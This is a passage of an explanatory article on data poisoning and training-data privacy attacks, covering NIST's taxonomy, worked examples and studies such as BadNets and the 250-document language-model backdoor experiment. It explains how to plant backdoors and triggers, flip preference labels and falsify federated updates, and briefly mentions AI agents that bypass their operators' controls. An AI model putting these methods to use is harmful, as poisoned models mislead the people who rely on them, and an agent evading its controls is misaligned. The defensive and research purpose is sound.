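# Data poisoning and privacy attacks on machine-learning systems, and how national frameworks propose to mitigate them

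## What are data poisoning and training-data privacy attacks, and who issues guidance on them?

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters a machine-learning system's training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In a training-data privacy attack, the attacker uses the finished model to recover facts about its training data, which may include medical records, private messages or trade secrets. Researchers study both under the name adversarial machine learning, a field that covers attacks exploiting the statistical nature of these systems and defences against them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

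### How a model learns from data

A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as an image or a row of measurements, with a label, the right answer for that example. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training searches for parameter values that bring the formula's outputs close to the labels.

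Consider a hospital that wants to forecast which patients will need readmission within 30 days of going home. Its examples are the records of past patients: age, diagnosis, length of stay, earlier admissions. The label is 1 for a patient who came back and 0 for one who did not. A simple model turns each item into a number, multiplies it by a parameter, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. A loss function then measures the error. For yes-or-no labels a usual choice is:

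- loss = −ln(*p*) if the patient came back
- loss = −ln(1 − *p*) if the patient did not

For a patient who did come back, a forecast of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.22 and a forecast of 0.2 gives about 1.61. The training algorithm calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would lower the average loss over all the records. It adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction, then repeats the process. When the loss stops falling, the hospital freezes the parameters and deploys the model, using it to make forecasts for new patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

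The training procedure does not check whether labels are true, so a false record changes the model's parameters just as a true one does. The parameters can also retain information about individual training records, which privacy attacks exploit.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in the same way, but on a far larger scale and in stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts billions of parameters so that the model predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. The text needs no separate labels, because the right answer is whatever comes next. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer continues the training on a smaller set of examples suited to a particular job, such as good answers to questions or a hospital's discharge notes.

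Developers could not write or even read that much text themselves, so they collect web pages that strangers wrote and can still edit, download datasets that other people assembled, and pay contractors for labels. Many organisations fine-tune an outside supplier's model instead of pre-training their own, so they inherit whatever the supplier's data put into its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues expect exposure to attack to grow with this reliance on pre-trained models. Even the hospital, which trains on its own records, depends on what clerks, doctors and partner clinics typed into them.

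### One model, attacked from both ends

Suppose an attacker takes over an account at one of those partner clinics and enters a few hundred false records in which patients with a certain rare kidney disease never come back after discharge. When the hospital next retrains its model, the forecasts for such patients drop, and staff no longer make the follow-up calls that a high forecast would have prompted. Because the disease is rare, the model's overall accuracy hardly changes, and a routine test may well miss the problem. The attacker could instead scramble labels throughout the data, making the forecasts useless for all patients. Or the attacker could add a disused billing code to every false record, so that the model later gives a low forecast to any patient whose record contains that code.

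An attacker can extract facts about the training data without access to the records system. Suppose the hospital lets other clinics query the model through a web form. Someone who already knows a neighbour's age, diagnosis and dates of stay can enter them and look at the forecast. In this attack, called membership inference, an unusually confident forecast hints that the neighbour's record was in the training data. If the hospital trained the model only on patients of its addiction clinic, the forecast would also suggest that the neighbour was treated there. And if the hospital had fine-tuned a language model on discharge notes, an outsider might get it to output passages from a real patient's note.

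Cryptographic methods can keep records hidden from everyone involved while a model is being trained, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the finished model may still leak information to people who interact with it.

### How NIST classifies attacks

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The scheme is useful mainly because attackers can be in such different positions, from an anonymous user of a web form to the engineer who wrote the training code.

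NIST divides AI systems into predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The readmission model is predictive, and a chatbot that drafts discharge letters is generative. The categories overlap somewhat because people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is favourable.

Poisoning attacks change the model itself during training. Evasion and prompt injection happen at deployment and leave the model's parameters unchanged. In evasion, the attacker alters an input, for example by making small changes to a picture of a stop sign so that a classifier outputs "speed limit". In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that a generative model processes.

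NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, which is to breach availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack denies other users a timely and reliable service. An integrity attack makes the model produce outputs that serve the attacker. A privacy attack leaks restricted information. NIST also counts theft of the model's parameters or design as a privacy attack, although this is a separate problem from leakage of training data. For generative systems, NIST adds misuse, where the attacker gets around the developer's protections against harmful uses. Under this system, one technique can appear under several headings. The taxonomy gives every attack an identifier, and model poisoning, in which the attacker directly tampers with parameters or training updates, has three, under availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. The supply-chain heading describes a route into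 the system more than a goal.

NIST lists six attacker capabilities for predictive systems. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment, or the learning algorithm's source code. Others may only have query access, which means they can submit inputs and read the outputs. The sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker supplies examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, a corrupt partner clinic would face this limit if the hospital took the labels from its own admissions log. The table shows which capabilities each training-data attack requires.

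| Attack | What the attacker gets | Goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | A model that performs badly on most inputs | Availability | Control of part of the training data |
| Targeted poisoning | A changed output on a few chosen inputs | Integrity | Control of part of the training data |
| Backdoor | Planted behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, word or phrase | Integrity; in generative AI also privacy | Control of part of the training data and of inputs at deployment |
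| Clean-label poisoning | Poisoning without any say over labels | Availability or integrity | Control of training examples but not their labels |
| Model poisoning | A corrupted model, without going through the data | Availability or integrity | Control of parameters or training updates |
| Membership inference | Evidence that a given record was in the training data | Privacy | Query access |
| Data extraction | Passages of the training data of a generative model | Privacy | Query access |

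According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control both during training and when the model is used, because the trigger has to be in the poisoned examples and again in the input that sets it off. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through the source code, particularly where an organisation outsources training. Model poisoning is most common in the supply chain and in federated learning. In the supply chain, a supplier can put malicious code into a model before selling it. In federated learning, participants (several hospitals, for instance) keep their records and send only model updates to a coordinator, who has to combine the updates without seeing the records.

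Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they can do. Someone who cannot change any training records may still have read them all, which makes a stronger attack possible. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture (the form of its formula) and the training settings. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to test how a system or defence holds up in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as ordinary users, which is why Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks the most practical. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two. Examples are a researcher at a neighbouring hospital whose patients resemble those in the training data, and a former employee who remembers the architecture but has no copy of the parameters. Any claim that a defence works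 therefore depends on which kind of attacker it was tested against.

Such claims also call for caution because Vassilev and colleagues find no information-theoretic security proofs for widely used machine-learning algorithms, whereas cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions. They describe many of the available defences as empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

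### The bodies that issue guidance, and their new names

Four US bodies matter most here, and three of them changed their names in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake".

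The new name refers to the same technology. The order's full text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines SI as whatever the existing federal statute defines as artificial intelligence, and agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI, so the scope of the term could still change. As Vincent notes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), researchers use "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human-level general intelligence, so a readmission model can count as SI in a federal document without meeting the researchers' definition.

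NIST keeps its name, but its AI centre does not. In slides from March, NIST (2026) still presented it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; the new name heads the official page of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects national-security networks, has likewise renamed its AI Security Center, as the page for NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* confirms. The Pentagon followed on 13 November with its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, in an official release summarised in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ("Department of War" is itself a secondary title that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of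 DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).)

| Body | Name before the order | Role |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce | Unchanged | Develops measurement methods and standards; publishes the taxonomy of attacks |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within NIST | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Industry's main government contact for testing; works on security guidelines; evaluates US and foreign systems |
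| Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC), within the NSA | Artificial Intelligence Security Center | Promotes secure AI in national-security systems and among defence suppliers |
| Super Intelligence Office (SIO), Department of Defense | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Leads the department's deployment of AI |

The NSA centre defines its subject as "protecting SI systems from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers both poisoning (learning) and privacy attacks (revealing). CAISSI's tasks include checking adversaries' systems for backdoors. The Pentagon's office, by contrast, mainly works to get AI into use. It supports the Maven Smart System, a platform for command and for combining intelligence, and the War Data Platform, which gives the department's developers standardised access to its data. It is uncertain how openly the office will now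 work. Vincent found in late November that its redesigned website named only two officials, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven.

### What force the guidance has

Most of what these bodies publish on poisoning and privacy is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues state that NIST's guidance "remains voluntary" and that the taxonomy creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also issued ten voluntary practices on AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation.

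Internal military policy binds people inside the organisation, but not software companies. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) cites a Military.com report that the Marine Corps instructed its personnel on 23 October to adopt the new terms, and added that security, privacy and acquisition rules do not change with the name.

The Pentagon can bind a company by writing requirements into a contract. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work, including cybersecurity, on the War Data Platform. A contract is the natural place to require a supplier to keep records of where its training data came from. It can also make voluntary NIST guidance mandatory for that supplier by naming the NIST document in its terms.

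Laws bind people whether or not they have agreed to them. An executive order doesn't reach that far. Trump could tell agencies which words to use, but only Congress can replace the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. A hospital can ignore NIST's taxonomy, but it must follow health-privacy law when it handles patients' records, even if it never trains a model on them.

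## How does poisoned data change what a model learns?

In a poisoning attack, the attacker contributes some of the training examples. The developer minimises the average loss over all the examples, so the resulting parameters are a compromise between the genuine data and the poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning, a division inspired by Cinà and colleagues' survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022). Clean-label poisoning can fall under more than one of these categories, because it is defined by the attacker's inability to write the labels rather than by the attacker's aim.

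### Availability poisoning

A nearest-centroid classifier is simple enough to poison by hand. It learns one thing about each class, the average position of that class's training points (the centroid), and gives a new point the label of the nearer centroid. Suppose class A has 100 points at 0 and class B has 100 points at 10. The boundary lies halfway between the centroids, at 5. An attacker who wants to make the classifier unreliable now adds ten false points at 50, all with the label A:

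- A's centroid moves from 0 to (100 × 0 + 10 × 50) / 110, or about 4.5
- the boundary moves from 5 to (4.5 + 10) / 2, or about 7.3

The poisoned model assigns new inputs between 5 and 7.3 to A, whereas the clean model would have assigned them to B. It still classifies the 200 genuine points correctly, so the harm at this stage depends on how many new inputs fall in that range. With 30 false points instead of ten, A's centroid moves to about 11.5, past B's, and the model labels every genuine A point as B.

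An attacker who cannot invent points may still be able to change labels. This attack, called label flipping, needs no knowledge of the model. In the example, it is much weaker than inventing points, since relabelling ten of the B points as A moves the boundary only from 5 to about 5.5. Vassilev and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker may have to relabel a large percentage of the data to ruin a model. The damage also depends on which labels are flipped, and *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes a method by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that raise the classification error most.

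Such a search is one case of a general problem with two levels. Write *D* for the genuine data, *P* for the poison and *θ* for the model's parameters:

- attacker: choose *P*, within the limits on what the attacker can insert, to maximise *A*(*θ*(*P*))
- developer: *θ*(*P*) is the *θ* that minimises the training loss on *D* and *P* together

*A* measures how well the finished model achieves the attacker's goal. In availability poisoning, it can be the model's error on new examples. In targeted poisoning, it is high when the model gives a chosen wrong answer to a chosen input. The attacker chooses *P* first, but *A* depends on the model the developer then trains, so the attacker has to judge each candidate *P* by the model it would produce.

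For the centroid classifier, the developer's half is easy to solve, because the average minimises the sum of squared distances to a class's points. Ten false A points at position *p* put the boundary at 5 + *p*/22, as long as A's centroid stays below B's. The attacker's best choice is therefore the highest *p* that the data checks allow, which is 50 if the system rejects values above 50.

Most models offer no such formula. A support vector machine, which draws the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes, falls in between because its solution has a known structure. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used this structure to calculate how a small shift in a poisoned point would move the boundary. They then moved the point step by step in the direction that increased the error. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses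 on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), another survey, a single point placed this way could raise the error on images of handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The attacker must know the algorithm and all its training data, which few outsiders do. An attacker who knows less usually designs the poisoned data using a substitute model and relies on it having a similar effect on the real one.

Attackers have the most opportunity to poison a model that keeps learning in use, as Biggio and colleagues point out in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). The earliest attacks support this, since they targeted security programs that learned from whatever traffic or mail arrived. Polygraph, a system for recognising computer worms, used features that recurred in suspicious network traffic as a worm's signature. In 2006, Perdisci and colleagues misled it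 by generating suspicious traffic with fake recurring features. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a related "allergy attack" that made Autograph, another such system, learn signatures that matched harmless traffic.

The spam-filter attack of 2008 was subtler because its poisoned examples were correctly labeled as spam. A filter based on Bayes' rule learns how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues wrote spam messages containing long sequences of words from ordinary correspondence. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as evidence of spam and began to block legitimate mail.

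Availability poisoning sharply lowers accuracy and similar measures, so developers can usually detect it by watching them. Poisoning is harder to detect in an industrial plant's anomaly detector, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings to allow for gradual changes in the plant. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate faulty sensors during retraining. The detector learns to treat the faulty readings as normal, so a later attack that produces them raises no alarm.

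### Targeted poisoning

An attacker who wants a model to make one particular error has a reason to preserve the rest of its behaviour, because a model that otherwise works well arouses no suspicion. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. She cannot alter the competitor's messages, which rules out evasion, but she can send emails that may end up in the filter's training data.

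An attacker who can write labels can easily poison the model by adding the target itself to the training set with the wrong label, because a neural network has enough adjustable parameters to fit that one example along with all the others. But a reviewer who looks at the example will see that it is mislabeled. Researchers have therefore concentrated on clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned example has the label an honest expert would give it.

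One way to do this is feature collision. A neural network's next-to-last layer turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise its content, and the last layer draws boundaries between classes in the space of those features. Two pictures that look different to a person can have almost identical features. Shafahi and colleagues start with a target, say a photograph of an aeroplane, and a base image, say a frog. They alter the frog's pixels slightly until its features nearly match the aeroplane's, with a penalty for changes that make the picture look less like a frog. A labeller correctly labels the altered picture "frog". During training, the model moves its boundary so that this spot in feature space counts as frog, and it then classifies the aeroplane, whose features lie at almost the same spot, as a frog too. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*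 (2019) describes a version with several poisoned frogs that surround the aeroplane in feature space, so that when the boundary shifts to include them, the aeroplane is also classified as a frog.

Shafahi and colleagues first tried the method on transfer learning, where a developer takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes most of it and retrains only the last layer for a new task. The task was to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target and one poisoned image. The attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong answer. Overall accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of only about 0.2 percentage points.

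The perfect score is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit them all, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues caution that attackers cannot generally expect 100%.

When the researchers let all the layers train, a single poisoned frog image no longer worked. Training changed the network's early layers so that the image's features moved back among those of other frogs, while the aeroplane's features stayed where they were. The researchers restored the attack, with success rates of up to 60%, by using about 50 poisoned images and overlaying each with a faint copy of the target, a technique called watermarking. The attacker also has to know the network that computes the features, because another network may give the same two images very different features. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural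 Nets* (2019) addresses this weakness by crafting the poison against several networks at once.

Gradient alignment exploits the way training updates a model's parameters. The developer's algorithm adjusts them according to the gradient, the calculated effect of each parameter on the loss. If the attacker could insert the target with a false label, its gradient would push the parameters towards the wrong answer, but a clean-label attacker cannot do this. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) instead makes tiny changes to correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target. It measures the match by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. If the match holds during training, each step that reduces the developer's loss on the poisoned images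 also reduces the attacker's loss on the target.

Gradient alignment is a shortcut for solving the two-level problem. Solving it exactly for a deep network is not feasible because it would require calculating how each pixel affects the entire training run. An earlier method, MetaPoison, approximated the answer by following training for a few steps at a time. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison needs as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data, whereas gradient alignment needs one trained model and about as much computation as a single pass.

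That saving let them attack models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. They altered 0.1% of the images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and got a network to misclassify a chosen picture. In one example, altered photographs of Labrador retrievers cause the model to misclassify an otter. The attacker in these tests knows the model's architecture but not its starting parameters, the order of the training images, or how they are randomly cropped. Such an attacker is more plausible than one with full knowledge, although keeping the architecture secret would still make the attack harder.

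Feature collision and gradient alignment rely on changing an input by tiny amounts, which is possible with pixels but not with words. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have tested nearly all targeted attacks of this kind only on images. Subpopulation attacks change the output for a whole group that shares certain features, as the false kidney-disease records would in the hospital example. These attacks are less restricted, because the attacker can poison text and tables just by flipping labels.

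### Why a backdoor leaves clean accuracy intact

In a targeted attack, the attacker must choose particular inputs before training begins. A backdoor lets the attacker target any input later, as long as they can add the trigger to it.

The hospital's readmission model shows why ordinary testing misses the result. Suppose the false records with the disused billing code all carry the label 0. The model's formula includes the term *w* × *c*, where *w* is a parameter and *c* is 1 if the record contains the code and 0 if not. If the formula's total is converted into a probability *p* in the usual way, a record with label *y* changes *w* by an amount proportional to (*p* − *y*) × *c*. Genuine records have a *c* of 0, so they don't change *w*, however many there are, and the false records lower it.

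Suppose *w* ends at −4. Adding the code to a patient's record would then lower a forecast of 0.8 to about 0.07. Forecasts for records without the code do not depend on *w*, so a test on genuine patients cannot reveal its value. However, the false records also affect parameters that all patients share, so a backdoor can reduce accuracy on clean records.

Gu and colleagues demonstrated the first backdoor of this kind in neural networks. They consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and accepts the model if it scores well on test data the company has never seen. In their first experiment, on handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where clean images were always dark. They copied some of the training images, added the pixel, gave the copies false labels and trained on the enlarged set. Across the 90 possible pairings of a true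 digit with a false one, the error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a model trained only on clean data. At least 99.9% of the images with the trigger got the attacker's label. In a variant where the trigger caused each digit to be labelled as the next one up, the first layer of the poisoned networks contained pattern detectors that seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger.

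Their second experiment used photographs of US traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Each of three poisoned models read over 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs:

| Trigger | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | n/a |
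| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

As Gu and colleagues argue, the averages would pass most acceptance tests. But accuracy on speed-limit signs, the class into which the attack pushes stop signs, is noticeably lower than an unpoisoned model's, by 12 percentage points for the bomb trigger. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect on each class might have become suspicious. In the digit experiments, poisoning a larger share of the images made the trigger more reliable but also raised the error on clean images. The researchers also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

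Retraining a model on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor, because the clean data contains no examples of the trigger. Gu and colleagues took a poisoned model that recognised US traffic signs and retrained its last layers to recognise Swedish ones. Its accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs but 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a sticker that appeared in none of the Swedish training images. The early layers still detected the sticker and passed that signal to the retrained layers.

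The same attack is harder when the attacker cannot control the labels. The attacker can then add the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, such as a speed-limit sign with a sticker and its true label. The model can recognise such an image without using the sticker, which helps explain why these clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned samples. Researchers have also made triggers less conspicuous. Vassilev and colleagues list reflections in photographs, sunglasses and earrings in face recognition, sounds in live speech, and changes to characters, words or sentences in text.

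### Model poisoning and federated learning

An attacker with access to the parameters can change them directly, without poisoning the data. Gu and colleagues strengthened their Swedish backdoor this way, by identifying the neurons that responded to the sticker and multiplying the weights leading into them. Multiplying by 20 lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and from 74.9% to 68.3% on clean signs. A supplier can also tamper with the training software. In the Dropout Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues class as a supply-chain attack, the adversary manipulates choices that are normally random during training, making the model less accurate on selected classes without altering its training data.

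Federated learning gives this kind of access to every participant. Imagine ten hospitals training a shared readmission model. Each calculates how it would like to change the parameters, and the coordinator applies the average of the ten proposals. A dishonest hospital could poison its own records and follow the procedure faithfully, but the other nine would dilute its influence. It does better to falsify the update. If the honest hospitals each propose to raise a certain parameter by 0.1, and the attacker wants the shared model to lower it by 0.5, the attacker sends −5.9:

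(9 × 0.1 − 5.9) / 10 = −0.5

One extreme value distorts the average here, just as it distorted the centroid. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks model replacement or model boosting, and attackers can use them to change a few chosen outputs or to plant a backdoor. Attackers have also degraded whole models, but this usually requires controlling a large percentage of the participants. The coordinator could reject an update as extreme as −5.9, though attackers have learned to make updates that pass such filters.

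Most backdoors planted in this way disappear unless the compromised participants take part regularly, even though honest participants never see the trigger. The billing code had its own parameter in the readmission formula, but in a deep network, the parameters that detect a trigger may also process ordinary inputs. Honest training can then overwrite them while improving something else. Vassilev and colleagues also report that a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker puts it in the parameters the model uses least, which fits this explanation.

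### NIST's identifiers and the case of language models

NIST's taxonomy has separate indexes for predictive and generative AI, and several poisoning attacks appear in only one of them.

| Attack | Identifier | In the generative index? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning for availability | NISTAML.013 | Yes, under availability and integrity | Worm-signature and spam-filter attacks |
| Clean-label poisoning | NISTAML.012 | No | Altered images with true labels (Shafahi and colleagues) |
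| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | Yes | Gradient alignment (Geiping and colleagues) |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | Yes, under integrity and privacy | Stickers on stop signs (Gu and colleagues) |
| Clean-label backdoor | NISTAML.021 | No | Reflections as a trigger |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.011 (availability), .026 (integrity), .051 (supply chain) | Only .051 | False updates in federated learning; Dropout Attack |

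These identifiers come from the March 2025 edition and may change. NIST has announced an error on one page of the index, according to the publication record for Vassilev and colleagues. However, the predictive-AI identifiers in the table match the headings in the body of the document. Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems (AI that can take actions as well as produce text) and has a separate index for attacks on them.

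The generative index has no entry for clean-label poisoning, and the distinction loses much of its meaning for language models. In pre-training the next word serves as the label, so whoever writes a passage supplies both the input and the label. If an attacker publishes many pages in which a made-up product name precedes the words "is completely safe", training raises the probability of that continuation. As with the billing code, genuine text that never mentions the name does little to correct the association. A false claim about a well-known product is harder to plant because it has to compete with everything else written about it. The poison must also survive the later stages of training, which change how the model answers.

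Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. An attacker can write bad answers to one kind of request, which is targeted poisoning, or to any request that contains a trigger phrase, which is a backdoor. A tuning set is far smaller than a pre-training corpus, so each example has more influence, but a developer also has a better chance of reading them all. Reviewers may still miss a bad answer that looks competent, such as working code with a subtle security flaw.

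Preference data records which of two answers to the same request a person judged better. The developer often uses it to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. A common loss for one comparison is −ln(*s*), where *s* is the probability that the reward model gives to the person's choice, calculated from the difference between the two scores. Suppose a good answer scores 2 points more than a bad one. An honest comparison then has a loss of about 0.13. If an attacker working as a rater marks the bad answer as better, the loss is about 2.13, and training reduces it by narrowing or even reversing the gap between the scores.

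This is also label flipping, but the false label affects the language model indirectly, through the reward model. The developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so if the reward model has learned to score bad answers highly whenever a certain phrase appears, the language model will learn to give them. The attacker only rates answers and doesn't have to write any false text. Because people often disagree about which of two answers is better, a reviewer who finds one odd choice has little reason to suspect an attack.

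## How much poisoned data is enough, and how does it reach a training set?

An outsider who posts web pages, or who works as one rater among hundreds, controls a tiny part of a developer's data. Researchers used to measure that part as a percentage. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker 0.1% of a language model's pre-training text. Developers train larger models on more text, so attackers who needed a fixed percentage would have to write more poison for each new generation of models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that attackers need a fixed percentage. They kept the number of poisoned documents constant while the models and the clean data grew. The team came from the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

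### The 250-document experiment

The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. In each run, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

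The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, after which a poisoned model would produce random tokens. Anthropic explains that the team chose this effect partly because it can be measured directly in a pre-trained model, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning.

The team detected gibberish using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They gave every model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the models' continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

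With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent. But the number of documents needed was only roughly constant across model sizes. In Anthropic's chart for 250 documents, the smallest model began to respond about three-quarters of the way through training and ended with an increase of around 240, while the larger models ended between about 400 and 520. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlapped.

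### Why a fixed count differs from a fixed percentage

A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training text, that is:

- 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model
- 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, the attacker would have needed almost 22 times as many of them for the largest model as for the smallest. The table compares this with the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues assumed.

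| Model | Documents that sufficed | Documents needed at a constant 0.0035% | Documents needed at a constant 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 250 | 250 | about 7,100 |
| 13 billion parameters | 250 | about 5,400 | about 155,000 |

Genuine data almost never contains the trigger, as with the hospital's disused billing code, so adding more of it does little to weaken the association. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

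The researchers suspect that an attack's success depends on how many training updates include poisoned examples. A training algorithm processes examples in batches and updates the model's parameters once per batch. When the researchers packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, they needed more of them in total, which is consistent with this explanation.

Further tests showed the same pattern for other backdoors. The team continued training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the result. They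 also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. In datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the language switch work more than 80% of the time.

The count does depend on the training settings. In the 1,000-example dataset, the number needed for the same 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the team reduced the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. So 250 isn't a general threshold, and a developer can't assume that a dataset with 200 suspicious documents is safe.

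Dilution does protect against an attacker who wants to make the whole model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much perplexity on clean text rose as the corrupted share *ε* of pre-training tokens grew. The relative increase was roughly *C* × *ε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* are fitted constants.

Simple theory predicts an *a* of 2. A small share of poison shifts the parameters by an amount proportional to *ε*. Since the loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, the damage grows with the square of that shift, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues attribute this to data in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. They did not measure backdoors, so their result doesn't conflict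 with the fixed count for backdoors. General damage depends on the poison's share of the data because every clean document pulls the parameters back.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that gibberish is a fairly harmless effect compared with leaking data, and that the largest model in the experiment was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The 250-document result therefore makes such attacks more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour in a leading model. Anthropic also considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

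### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Before release, developers usually fine-tune a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which could remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not fine-tune the models they had poisoned to produce gibberish in this way. Further training on clean text did slowly weaken the backdoor in the Pythia model they had poisoned to switch to German.

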